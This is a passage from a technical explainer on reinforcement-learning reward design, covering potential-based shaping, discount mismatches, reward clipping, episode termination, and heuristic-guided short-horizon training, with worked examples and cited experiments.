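### A test for small tasks

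When a task is small enough to solve exactly, the designer can test a reward change without recognising its form, by solving the task under both reward functions and comparing the sets of best actions in every state. The comparison has to include ties, because creating or breaking a tie changes the set of optimal policies.

The ranking of all policies looks much harder to check, because there are so many of them, but one policy is enough. Skalse and Abate describe a transformation that removes the effects of shaping and redistribution from a reward function. They pick any policy, compute its values V, and replace each reward with the average of

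R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

over the possible next states. This is the policy's advantage for each action. Two reward functions therefore rank all policies in the same order exactly when the advantages of this one policy under the new rewards are a positive multiple of those under the old rewards, with the same multiple in every state.

In the single choice with rewards 3, 2 and 0, a policy that chooses at random has advantages of 4/3, 1/3 and −5/3. Changing the rewards to 7, 5 and 1 doubles the advantages to 8/3, 2/3 and −10/3, so the ranking stays the same. Changing the rewards to 3, 0 and 2 instead gives advantages of 4/3, −5/3 and 1/3. These are not the original advantages multiplied by a single number, so the ranking changes.

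Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between reward functions that fail the test. They scale the transformed rewards to a common size and compute a distance between 0 and 1, where 0 means that both functions rank all policies in the same order. If the distance is small, an agent that improves its policy under the new rewards can't lose much under the old ones. A large distance means that some improvement under the new rewards would lose a lot under the old ones, although the agent may never make it.

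### When the bonus and the agent use different discounts

The cancellation in the shaping proof works only if the bonus uses the same γ that the agent uses to discount its rewards. In practice the two can easily differ, because the bonus is often part of the environment's code while the discount is a setting of the learning algorithm, and someone may change one and forget the other.

Let the bonus use γ₁ and the agent γ₂. The bonus splits into two parts:

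γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is a correct shaping bonus for this agent, so it adds up to −Φ(s₀) and does not affect the optimal policy. The agent therefore behaves as if it received an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) at every step. It favors states with a high potential if γ₁ is larger than γ₂ and avoids them if γ₁ is smaller.

Skalse and Abate give a minimal example with three states, where the agent can go from the start to the end directly or through a middle state. The middle state has potential X and the others have potential 0. Entering the middle state adds γ₁X to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts X, which the agent discounts to γ₂X. The detour therefore gains (γ₁ − γ₂)X, or 0.04X when γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.95. If the direct route was originally better by 1, any X above 25 makes the detour optimal.

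A smaller mismatch does not by itself make the bonus safe, because a larger potential can compensate for it. Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different discounts, however close, some potential distorts the ranking of policies as much as their distance measure allows. The only exception is a task where actions have no influence on the next state. The size of the potential therefore matters as much as the difference between the discounts. An agent that stays forever in a state with potential Φ collects extra rewards worth

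(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ/(1 − γ₂)

which comes to 0.8Φ in the example above. If that is comparable to the rewards of the task itself, the bonus is no longer a hint about how to solve the task and has become part of the objective.

This has a consequence for the discount sweeps in the previous section. If the rewards include a shaping bonus, the experimenter has to recompute it for every training discount. Otherwise each run optimises a different mixture of task reward and potential, and a change in score may come from the bonus instead of the horizon. (A designer can also create the mismatch on purpose, so that an agent with a short horizon takes later rewards into account.)

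### Leaving γ out of the bonus

A common version of this mistake is to reward the agent with the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which sets γ₁ to 1 in the terms above. This looks natural because the agent gains reward for making progress and loses the same amount for undoing it.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 stands next to a goal. Its current state has potential 1, the goal has potential 0, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can enter the goal or wait where it is.

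- Entering earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.
- Waiting earns 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the agent faces the same choice again.

The two options tie, so the agent has no reason to finish the task. If the goal reward is only 0.9, entering earns −0.1 and waiting forever is optimal. With the correct bonus, each step of waiting would earn 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01. Waiting forever would then be worth −1 and entering −0.1, so the agent would enter. It would do the same for any positive goal reward.

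Raising the discount factor doesn't fix this. The mismatch adds (1 − γ)Φ to the reward at each step, so for any γ below 1, an agent that stays put forever collects (1 − γ)Φ/(1 − γ) = Φ, the full potential of its state. Even at γ = 1, where the plain difference is the correct bonus, waiting earns 0 and entering earns −0.1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its conditions for γ = 1 exclude tasks in which the agent can wait forever.

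The sign of the potential also matters. If the designer uses the negative distance to the goal, the state next to the goal has potential −1. Waiting there still earns 0, but entering the goal earns the goal reward plus 1, so the trap disappears. The same mistake can therefore go unnoticed in one project and ruin another. When the potential is zero at the goal and negative elsewhere, the extra term becomes a small penalty for being far away. This penalty can still change which of two routes the agent chooses, but it doesn't reward the agent for stopping.

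### Reward clipping

Developers of game-playing agents often clip rewards, replacing any above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1, so that they can use the same learning settings for games with very different scores. Unlike a shaping bonus, clipping can change the optimal policy, even when the agent makes only one choice.

Suppose the agent can have a reward of 1 at step 1 or a reward of 10 at step 20, with a discount of 0.99:

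| | 1 at step 1 | 10 at step 20 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.99 | 8.18 | later |
| Clipped rewards | 0.99 | 0.82 | earlier |
| Rewards divided by 10 | 0.10 | 0.82 | later |

The clipped agent chooses the earlier reward, as an impatient agent would, although its discount has not changed. With the original rewards, an agent would make that choice only at a discount below about 0.886, which corresponds to a horizon of 9 steps instead of 100. Raising the discount would not fix this, because both rewards are now 1, so the earlier one is worth more at every discount below 1 and the two tie at exactly 1. Dividing all rewards by 10 also brings them into the range from −1 to 1, but it preserves the right choice because it is a positive scaling.

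Clipping makes large rewards less attractive, so whether it makes an agent more or less patient depends on whether those rewards come early or late. If an agent can choose between a reward of 10 at step 1 and rewards of 1 at each of steps 2 to 6, the original returns are 9.9 and 4.8, so it should take the early reward. After clipping, the returns are 0.99 and 4.8, so the agent waits.

Clipping is safe when it divides every reward by the same positive number. For example, if a task has only rewards of −5, 0 and 5, clipping turns them into −1, 0 and 1, which is the same as dividing by 5. Clipping can change the optimal policy when it makes rewards of different sizes equal, or shrinks some rewards and leaves others unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove a related condition for the ranking of runs and parts of runs. A change to the rewards of possible transitions can preserve that ranking only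 if larger rewards stay larger, equal rewards stay equal, and zero stays zero. Clipping 10 and 1 to the same value violates this condition. The square root meets it for non-negative rewards but still changed the optimal choice in the coin-flip example, so meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

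## Adding a shaping bonus while keeping the discount

A potential-based bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) preserves the optimal policy for any potential Φ, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. Training can speed up, slow down or fail depending on the potential, how the code handles the end of an episode, and a constant offset that makes no difference in theory.

### Choosing the potential

The ideal potential of each state is its optimal value. Optimal actions then earn a shaped reward of zero on average and all others earn less, so the agent only has to look at the next reward. In the two-path task without discounting, the optimal values are 2 at the start, 0.5 after going left and 2 after going right. Going left therefore earns a shaped reward of 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1, and going right earns 0 + 2 − 2 = 0.

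Designers rarely know these values, so they use a rough guess such as the negative distance to the goal. The scale of the guess affects learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive limits for tasks with a reward only at the goal. If that reward is 1 and all value estimates start at zero, potentials should lie between 0 and 1. If the potential next to the goal is above 1, the step into the goal gives a negative total reward, so the agent's first success lowers its value estimate for the action that reached the goal. If potentials are below 0, the agent gets a bonus for entering any state that ends the episode, including a bad one.

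Even a nearly perfect potential may not help much. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) solved a trading game mathematically, ignoring only the limits on trading speed, and used the resulting values as the potential for PPO. Over five pairs of runs, the mean payoff rose by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, but it fell in two of the pairs. The bonus clearly didn't make the game easy, though five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain.

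### Where an episode ends

As the proof in the previous section showed, the discounted bonuses over an episode of N steps add up to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential is fixed, but the agent can influence where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonus, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever the discount γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

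The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The last bonus is then −Φ(s), which cancels the potential the agent has built up. Leaving out the last bonus doesn't work, because the states just before the end can also have different potentials.

Under the terminal rule, in a task with a reward only at the goal, all failed episodes from the same start get the same return, however close they came. To avoid this, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

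Time limits need more care because they can end an episode before the task is over. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, calls this truncation and distinguishes it from termination, where the task is over and no rewards remain. After a truncation, the learner should add an estimate of the last state's value. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that, in a grid world with two goals, an agent that left out this estimate failed to learn the best policy for the task without a time limit.

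Researchers handle the potential at a time limit differently. Grześ and Müller and Kudenko set it to zero, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep its usual value. Either choice can be right, because the potential has to match the value update. With shaping, the learner's estimate for the last state approaches V(s_N) − Φ(s_N). If the update includes this estimate, the last step contributes

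r + γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s_N) − Φ(s_N)]

and the two terms with Φ(s_N) cancel. Setting the potential to zero here would leave an error of −γΦ(s_N). If the update instead treats the last state as worth nothing, nothing cancels γΦ(s_N), so the potential has to be zero.

### The bonus as a set of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a potential-based bonus does the same thing as a different set of initial values. Imagine two Q-learning agents that store their values in a table. Agent A starts with values Q₀ and receives the bonus. Agent B starts with Q₀ + Φ and receives no bonus. After the same experience, agent A changes its estimate in proportion to

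r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Agent B's values are higher by the potential of each state, so it changes its estimate in proportion to

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

which is the same number. The tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so both agents behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values, as nearly all do. The result also holds for Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods. Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table of values should simply fill in the potential at the start. (The terminal rule follows too: a final state is worth zero by definition, so its starting value must be zero.)

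The effect of the initial values fades as the learner gets more data, so if a learner solves its problem exactly, a correct shaping bonus does not make it any more far-sighted.

A learner that judges actions by a short window of rewards does change. Over n steps, it sees a total of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) replaces the rewards after the window. If the potential estimates those rewards well, the learner can choose well without seeing them. Eck, Soh and colleagues use this in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* to improve a planner that sees only part of the state, without making it plan further ahead.

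PPO lies between these two cases because it combines a limited run of rewards with the estimates of a critic, a network that predicts values. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic has learned V − Φ perfectly, the bonus cancels out of generalized advantage estimation, the formula PPO uses to judge actions. The bonus can therefore help or harm PPO only while the critic's estimates are still wrong.

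### Progress and the per-step term

The bonus has two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The bracketed part rewards progress, and the rest is a per-step term that depends only on the agent's current state. The guarantee depends on this second term, because without it the bonus is the plain difference that made an agent wait beside its goal in the previous section.

The per-step term can nevertheless make training rewards misleading. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use the potential −b/B, where b is the current distance to the goal and B the distance at the start. With γ = 0.99, the per-step term is 0.01b/B. The agent receives it even when it turns on the spot or bumps into a wall, and it receives more the further it is from the goal. For an agent that never gets any closer than the start, the bonuses add up as follows:

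| Steps | Undiscounted sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 324 | 3.24 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 1.1 in undiscounted bonuses: 1 for progress and 0.1 from the per-step term. The discounted sum of its bonuses is exactly 1. Waiting can therefore never earn a larger discounted bonus than finishing, but the undiscounted sum grows without limit as the agent waits. On a plot of undiscounted shaped rewards, an agent that fails for 324 steps can look better than one that succeeds. Plotting the original rewards is safer.

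### Choosing the offset

Adding the same constant to every non-terminal potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it affects which actions the agent repeats early in training. If all of a Q-learning agent's values start at Q₀, its first update raises an action's value only when the shaped reward exceeds (1−γ)Q₀. Ideally, this happens for every step towards higher potential and for no step that moves back or stays in place.

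A penalty of −1 per step can make every action fail. The agent then keeps trying new actions and makes little use of the potential. Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding β/(γ−1) to the non-terminal potentials, which adds β to the bonus at every step that doesn't end the episode. They choose

β = (1−γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the usual reward per step. With a reward of −1 and starting values of zero, β is 1 and exactly cancels the penalty.

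The agent gets the difference back when the episode ends. At γ = 0.95, β = 1 lowers every non-terminal potential by 20, so any step that ends the episode earns an extra 20. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero at time limits, so running out of time earned the extra 20 too. In a grid world with a step penalty, some runs with β = 1 learned very quickly, but in others the agent never learned because it kept returning to a place where time had once run out. When only the goal gave a reward, the matching offset was the only one tested that led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, although the potential was a perfect guide in every run.

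With neural networks, an exact match isn't possible, because starting values vary between states and drift during training. The general pattern still held for DQN. On Mountain Car, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley and gets a reward of −1 per step, β = 1 gave the best results, and β = 0 was the only other setting that reliably solved the task. On Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and gets a reward of 1 per step, β values of zero or below beat training without shaping, and positive values failed almost completely.

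An offset can't fix a potential that rises too slowly. When potentials are positive, a step that raises the potential by δ earns a positive bonus only if

δ > (1−γ)Φ(s)/γ

Suppose the potential Φ rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 200 steps, or 0.005 per step. At γ = 0.99, every correct step after about the halfway point earns a negative bonus. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially. If 32^Φ replaces Φ as the potential, any step that raises Φ by more than about 0.003 earns a positive bonus, so all 200 steps do.

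### An experiment with walls and lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested several bonuses on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent has to cross a 9×9 map through the single gap in a line of wall (SimpleCrossing) or lava (LavaCrossing). The map changes every episode, and each episode lasts at most 324 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of up to 1, and stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 area around it.

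The researchers preregistered their conditions and main tests. They ran PPO 160 times, with 10 seeds per condition, a discount of 0.99 and three million steps per run. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the shortest path around obstacles. A third bonus, which was not potential-based, rewarded every gain in the straight-line potential but did not penalize losses. The table shows the average success rate over all of training and the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

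| Bonus | Wall, 7×7 | Wall, 5×5 | Lava, 7×7 | Lava, 5×5 | Early deaths, 7×7 | Early deaths, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight line | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Shortest path | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Gains only | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – | 7.7% | – |

The shortest-path potential helped on LavaCrossing with both views, although the comparison with no bonus was borderline for the larger view (p = 0.0499). Agents without the bonus mostly failed on this task because they didn't find the gap that the shortest path goes through. The straight-line potential often leads agents into the lava, and it didn't clearly help on either task. With the small view on SimpleCrossing, it significantly slowed learning.

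The bonus for stepping into lava partly explains the early deaths. The potentials are negative before the episode ends but must be zero in lava, so halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns a straight-line bonus of 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Dying is never optimal, because the discounted bonuses over a whole episode add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, but an untrained agent hasn't learned that yet. Deaths rose much more with the straight-line potential even though both potentials must be zero in lava, so where the potential leads the agent must matter too.

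Lowering the potential of squares next to lava didn't help because, under the formula, the agent loses 0.118 in reward when it enters such a square and gets the same amount back when it steps into the lava. A designer who wants fewer deaths during training needs some other safeguard.

### Loops

None of the 20 runs with the gains-only bonus learned the task. Walking back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. Repeated forever, this is worth

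0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

which is about as much as the agent can get by going to the goal. Under the potential-based version, the same loop earns almost nothing.

Reward functions written by language models often have this flaw. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found that "reward flooding", where bonuses pile up without the agent completing the task, was one of two common failures. Their rewards were not potential-based and had no guarantee, but they could still be very useful. On a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, repeated revision of the reward function raised success from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. One of their warning signs was a high shaped reward with a low success rate. (A correct bonus with negative potentials can also trigger that warning, because of the per-step term.)

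Some agents with a correct bonus also got stuck in loops. On SimpleCrossing with the small view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all the runs without a bonus learned. In the failed runs, the total undiscounted reward was 2.51 to 2.77 for episodes that ran out of time and 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal. The per-step term seemed to cause the loops.

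To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to all non-terminal potentials, which turns the bonus for standing still into a small penalty. Episodes that ran out of time now earned less than successful ones, but 2 of 10 runs still never learned, and loops were about as common as before, so the per-step term alone doesn't explain the failures. The critic may be unable to learn V − Φ because it sees only a small part of the map, while Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map. Automatic rescaling of the rewards is another possible cause, but neither has been tested.

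The shift also meant that the agent lost up to 0.92 in bonus on the step into the goal, which may have created a new difficulty while removing the old one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose this experiment after seeing the first results. They ran it only on SimpleCrossing, so it does not show whether an offset would reduce deaths in lava.

The study covers one algorithm with default settings on two small maps, and agents with memory might not get stuck in the same way. Computing the shortest path also requires a full map during training. A full map is easy to get in a simulator, but a designer without one may have only the straight-line distance, which didn't help here.

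### Potentials that change or depend on actions

A designer may want to improve the potential during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for example, keeps updating it with the help of a model that interprets images. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the bonus uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

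F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Suppose an agent enters a state when its potential is 2, and an update raises that potential to 5 before the agent leaves. The bonus for leaving must still subtract 2, because subtracting 5 would leave an unmatched penalty of 3. If each bonus subtracts the potential the state had on entry, the sum cancels as before, even if the potential never settles, as long as it stays bounded and is zero at terminal states. However, the shaping bonus is no longer equivalent to a choice of starting values, because those are set before the potential changes.

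For algorithms that store old experience and learn from it repeatedly, Bahrpeyma warns against updating only one of the two potentials in a stored step. Recomputing both with the current potential gives a valid bonus, but the learner then faces a slightly different problem after each update, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will be stable.

Potentials can also depend on the action, which lets a designer recommend particular moves. The learned action values are then lower by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent has to add it back before choosing. If two actions are worth 5 and 4 and have potentials of 3 and 0, their learned values are 2 and 4, and the agent will pick the worse action unless it adds the potentials back.

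A method that Harutyunyan and colleagues published in 2015 gets this wrong. It learns an action-dependent potential from arbitrary advice, starting at zero, and adds back only that initial zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the method can change the optimal policy, because once the potential has been learned, the bonus equals the advice and the agent treats the advice as ordinary reward. Adding back the current potential restores the guarantee, but in the paper's experiments it also removed the gain in speed.

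Their alternative learns from the original rewards and uses the advice only to influence which actions the agent chooses. This influence shrinks to zero during training, so bad advice can't affect the final policy. In small tasks, the method sped up learning when the advice was good. But *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* found that on Montezuma's Revenge, the method did no better than an ordinary exploration bonus without that guarantee.

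## Solving a long task with a short horizon

A correct shaping bonus does not change the discount, so the agent still has to solve the task over its full horizon. Lowering the discount makes learning easier, but it removes part of the value of every future state. A designer who knows that value can add the missing part to the rewards, and an agent with any horizon, even a single step, can then solve the original task.

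### Moving a task to another discount

Let V* be the optimal values at the task discount γ. They satisfy the Bellman equation

V*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV*(s′)]

For any other discount γ′, the last term splits into two parts:

V*(s) = maxₐ E[r + (γ − γ′)V*(s′) + γ′V*(s′)]

Now treat the first two terms as a new reward, r′ = r + (γ − γ′)V*(s′). The line becomes the Bellman equation of a task with reward r′ and discount γ′. For γ′ below 1 this equation has only one bounded solution, so V* is also the optimal value function of the new task. The optimal action values stay the same as well, and with them the optimal actions and the size of every action gap. (If γ is 1, episodes must end, and V* is zero wherever they do.)

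In the two-path task, with γ = 1 and γ′ = 0.2, the calculation goes as follows:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0, then 2 |
| Their value at 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| V* after the first step | 0.5 | 2 |
| New rewards | 0.9, then 0.5 | 1.6, then 2 |
| Their value at 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The agent again goes right, and the two values are the undiscounted totals of the original task.

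The change is guaranteed to preserve only the optimal policies. The new reward for a step includes part of what an optimal agent would collect afterwards, whether or not the actual agent will collect it. This makes the starting value too high for a policy that acts well at first and then makes mistakes. At γ′ = 0, those later mistakes don't affect the starting value at all.

Some reward functions depend only on the state the agent is in, so they cannot pay different amounts for different actions. The corresponding formula for them is

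R′(s) = V*(s) − γ′ maxₐ E[V*(s′)]

This also keeps V* and the optimal policies, as long as γ′ is above 0. At γ′ = 0, all actions in a state tie because they earn the same immediate reward. The action gaps are multiplied by γ′/γ, since actions differ only through the discounted value of the next state. Lowering the discount from 1 to 0.2 would cut every gap to a fifth, so a designer who can attach rewards to actions or transitions should do so.

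### Greedy agents and hidden discounts

At γ′ = 0, the new reward is r + γV*(s′), which is the optimal action value. As with a perfect shaping potential, the agent only needs to consider the next reward. In the two-path task, that reward is 1 for going left and 2 for going right. Since designers rarely know V*, the exact result is useful mainly as a standard for judging approximations.

An observer can't work out an agent's discount from its optimal behaviour in one environment without already knowing the rewards. An agent that goes right in the two-path task may have a discount of 1 and the original rewards, or a discount of 0.2 and the new ones. The formula also works when raising the discount, so for any two discounts strictly between 0 and 1, any reward function at the first has a counterpart at the second with exactly the same optimal policies.

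Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume a discount before it can infer rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if the inferred rewards are then used with a different discount, however close, they are not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies, unless actions have no effect on the next state. This holds for agents that act optimally and for the two standard models of agents that act with some randomness.

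Suppose an observer of the two-path task assumes a discount of 0.2. The new rewards in the table fit the agent's behaviour. They would still fit if the left path's rewards were changed to −0.1 and then 5.5, because that path would still be worth 1.0 at that discount. At a discount of 1, however, the left path would be worth 5.4 and the right path 3.6, so an agent trained on the changed rewards would take the wrong path.

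Assuming the wrong discount causes the same trouble. This is hard to avoid with people, because most methods assume that the weight of a reward falls by a constant factor per step. Skalse and Abate cite a large behavioural literature in which human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with the weight falling quickly at first and more slowly later.

Watching the agent under a second discount can help an observer infer its rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, for agents that also value randomness, the optimal policies at two different discounts determine the rewards up to a constant. From one policy, the observer cannot separate immediate reward from the value of what comes next, because the policy carries no direct information about the value function. Watching the agent under sufficiently different transition probabilities, instead of a second discount,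 also works.

### Solving a task by balancing its rewards

*MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of algorithms that move towards the greedy form step by step instead of computing V* first. This approach, called reward balancing, always uses the rule of taking the action with the highest immediate reward, and changes the rewards until that rule is optimal, whereas an ordinary algorithm keeps the rewards fixed and improves the policy.

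Each change replaces the reward r with r + γδ(s′) − δ(s), where δ assigns a number to every state. This adds a potential-based bonus at the full task discount, so it preserves the advantage of every action under every policy and lowers the value of each state by δ(s). Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such changes can turn each reward function into exactly one "normal" form, in which all optimal values are zero. Their test for normal form is whether the largest reward available in every state is zero. If it is, always choosing the action with the largest immediate reward earns zero at every step and no policy can earn more, so this greedy policy is optimal at any discount.

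A simple rule illustrates the process on the undiscounted two-path task. In each round, let δ(s) be the largest reward available in state s.

| | Left, first step | Right, first step | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.5 | 0 | left |
| After one round | 0.5 | 1.5 | right |
| After two rounds | −1 | 0 | right |

The rewards for the second step, 0.5 and 2, drop to zero in the first round because the rule moves them back to the actions that lead to that step. At the start state, the rule subtracts 0.5 in the first round and 1.5 in the second, for a total of 2, which is the state's optimal value.

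According to Baroncini and colleagues, the original sampling method needs about as much data as the best versions of Q-learning and can run fully in parallel. Their own version chooses each change by looking several rounds ahead, and in simulations it found better policies than the original. They warn that an inaccurate model of the environment can leave two actions with a reward of zero when only one is optimal in the real task, and the greedy rule may then pick the wrong one.

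### Using a guess instead of the optimal values

A designer who has only a rough idea of V* can use it in the same formula. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call the guess a heuristic, h, and their method HuRL. It sets the training discount to γ′ = λγ, where λ lies between 0 and 1, and changes the reward to

r + (γ − γ′)h(s′)

With λ = 1 this is the original task, and with λ = 0 only the next reward counts. If h is zero everywhere, HuRL only lowers the discount. Ordinary training with a low discount is therefore HuRL where the designer guesses that all states are equally good.

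The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the original environment, in episodes of the usual length, and stores each step with its original reward.
2. The algorithm picks the current λ, which normally rises over training.
3. It computes the altered rewards for the stored steps.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm trains on them at the discount λγ.

HuRL is closely related to shaping. If an agent with discount γ′ receives a shaping bonus computed at γ, with h as the potential, that bonus differs from the correct one, which is computed at γ′. HuRL adds exactly this difference to the reward. Leaving out the correct bonus keeps the values on their original scale. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and h is within the range of possible returns, the new values are also within that range.

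Lowering the discount also makes a wrong guess harder to correct. Under ordinary shaping, the guess works like a set of starting values, which the agent gradually corrects as it learns from data. In HuRL the guess is part of the objective, so training on more data at the same λ only makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### How good the guess has to be

In the two-path task, only the guesses for the states after the first step matter. The table shows how these guesses change the range of training discounts at which going right is optimal.

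| Guess after left | Guess after right | Right is optimal at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 (both exact) | every discount |
| 0 | 0 | γ′ above 1/3 |
| 0 | 0.3 | γ′ above 1/6 |
| 10 | 10.3 | γ′ above 1/6 |
| 3 | 2 | γ′ above 0.6 |

The third guess is far too low on the right, but it halves the critical discount. The fourth is far too high and also halves it, because only the difference between the two states matters. Cheng and colleagues prove the general result that adding a constant to h changes neither the bias nor the regret of any policy. The size of the difference still matters, so their conclusion that only the ordering of states matters is too strong. At γ′ = 0.2, the difference has to exceed 0.25, so a difference of 0.1 would still send the agent left even though it orders the states correctly.

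Adding a constant to h is harmless only if it doesn't change the incentive to end an episode. The proof concerns tasks that go on forever. In code, a final state normally has a value of zero, so adding 10 to h everywhere else gives the agent an extra reward of 10(γ − γ′) for each step that doesn't end the episode. At γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.95, an agent that never finishes would collect extra rewards with a discounted total of 8. Designers of episodic tasks should therefore choose the constant carefully, as they must for a shaping potential.

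For the general case, Cheng and colleagues split the return an agent loses, compared with an optimal one, into two parts:

V*(s₀) − V(s₀) = bias + regret

Regret comes from imperfect learning. It is the total amount by which the actions along the agent's path fall short of the best actions in the short-horizon task. Bias is the loss that remains when the agent solves the short-horizon task perfectly, and it comes from errors in h. A lower λ makes regret easier to reduce, but it gives errors in h more weight.

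Regret is summed using the task discount γ, although the agent trains at γ′. A mistake 100 steps into the episode therefore still adds nearly as much to the regret as it should under the task. A learner that only improved its return from the starting state at γ′ would give such late mistakes too little weight, and at γ′ = 0 it would learn nothing beyond its first action. Algorithms such as Q-learning avoid this problem because they learn action values in all the states they store.

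The bias also has a limit. Suppose h is within ε of V* in every state, after adding whatever constant makes it fit best. The bound in the paper is loose, but an intermediate step of its proof simplifies to

bias ≤ 2(γ − γ′)ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 8ε at γ′ = 0.95, 18ε at γ′ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ′ = 0. So a fully greedy agent (γ′ = 0) needs a guess about 25 times as accurate as an agent with a 20-step horizon (γ′ = 0.95) to get the same guarantee.

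### Why low guesses are safer

Guesses that are too low do less harm than guesses that are too high. Another of the paper's bounds on the bias has two terms. The first adds up, along an optimal policy's path, how far h falls below V*. The second adds up, along the agent's own path, how far h exceeds what is achievable in the short-horizon task.

An underestimate therefore matters only where the agent should go, while an overestimate matters anywhere the agent might go, and it draws the agent there. The first sum also discounts errors by γ′ and the second by γ. With γ′ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, an error of the same size at every step is multiplied by 20 in the first sum and by 100 in the second.

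Cheng and colleagues call a guess "improvable" if, in every state,

h(s) ≤ maxₐ E[r + γh(s′)]

In other words, some action always leads to at least as much return as h predicts. They prove that the second term can then never be positive. The values of any actual policy meet this condition, and so does a guess of zero if no reward is negative. The last guess in the table fails it because it assigns a value of 3 to the state reached by going left, where the only available reward is 0.5. The guarantees of search algorithms such as A* require the opposite property, a heuristic that never underestimates the return.

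A ten-state chain in the same paper shows that an improvable guess can still be a bad one. The agent starts in the third state, with a small reward nearby on the left. To do better it has to go right and accept a penalty on the way. At the task discount of 0.9 it should always go right, but at 0.45 with no guess it acts short-sightedly. The researchers then tried two guesses at λ = 0.5, each the value function of a real policy:

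- With the values of the short-sighted policy as h, the agent still didn't find the optimal policy.
- With the values of a policy that moves at random, it did.

The random policy has the lower return from the starting state, but its values are the more useful guess because they rise and fall along the chain as the optimal values do. Choosing between the two guesses by the quality of their policies would therefore have picked the wrong one. The bad guess stops doing harm once λ is close enough to 1.

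A designer with recorded data can use algorithms that estimate values pessimistically, giving low estimates where data are missing. In theory, these estimates are good as long as the data cover the states that an optimal policy visits. Cheng and colleagues tried a simple version on simulated robots, setting the value of unfamiliar states to the lowest return in the data. It did slightly better than plain regression on one robot and worse on two. This version did not meet the conditions of their theorem, so the experiment doesn't refute the theorem, but it also doesn't show that pessimism helps in practice.

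### Experiments on robots and games

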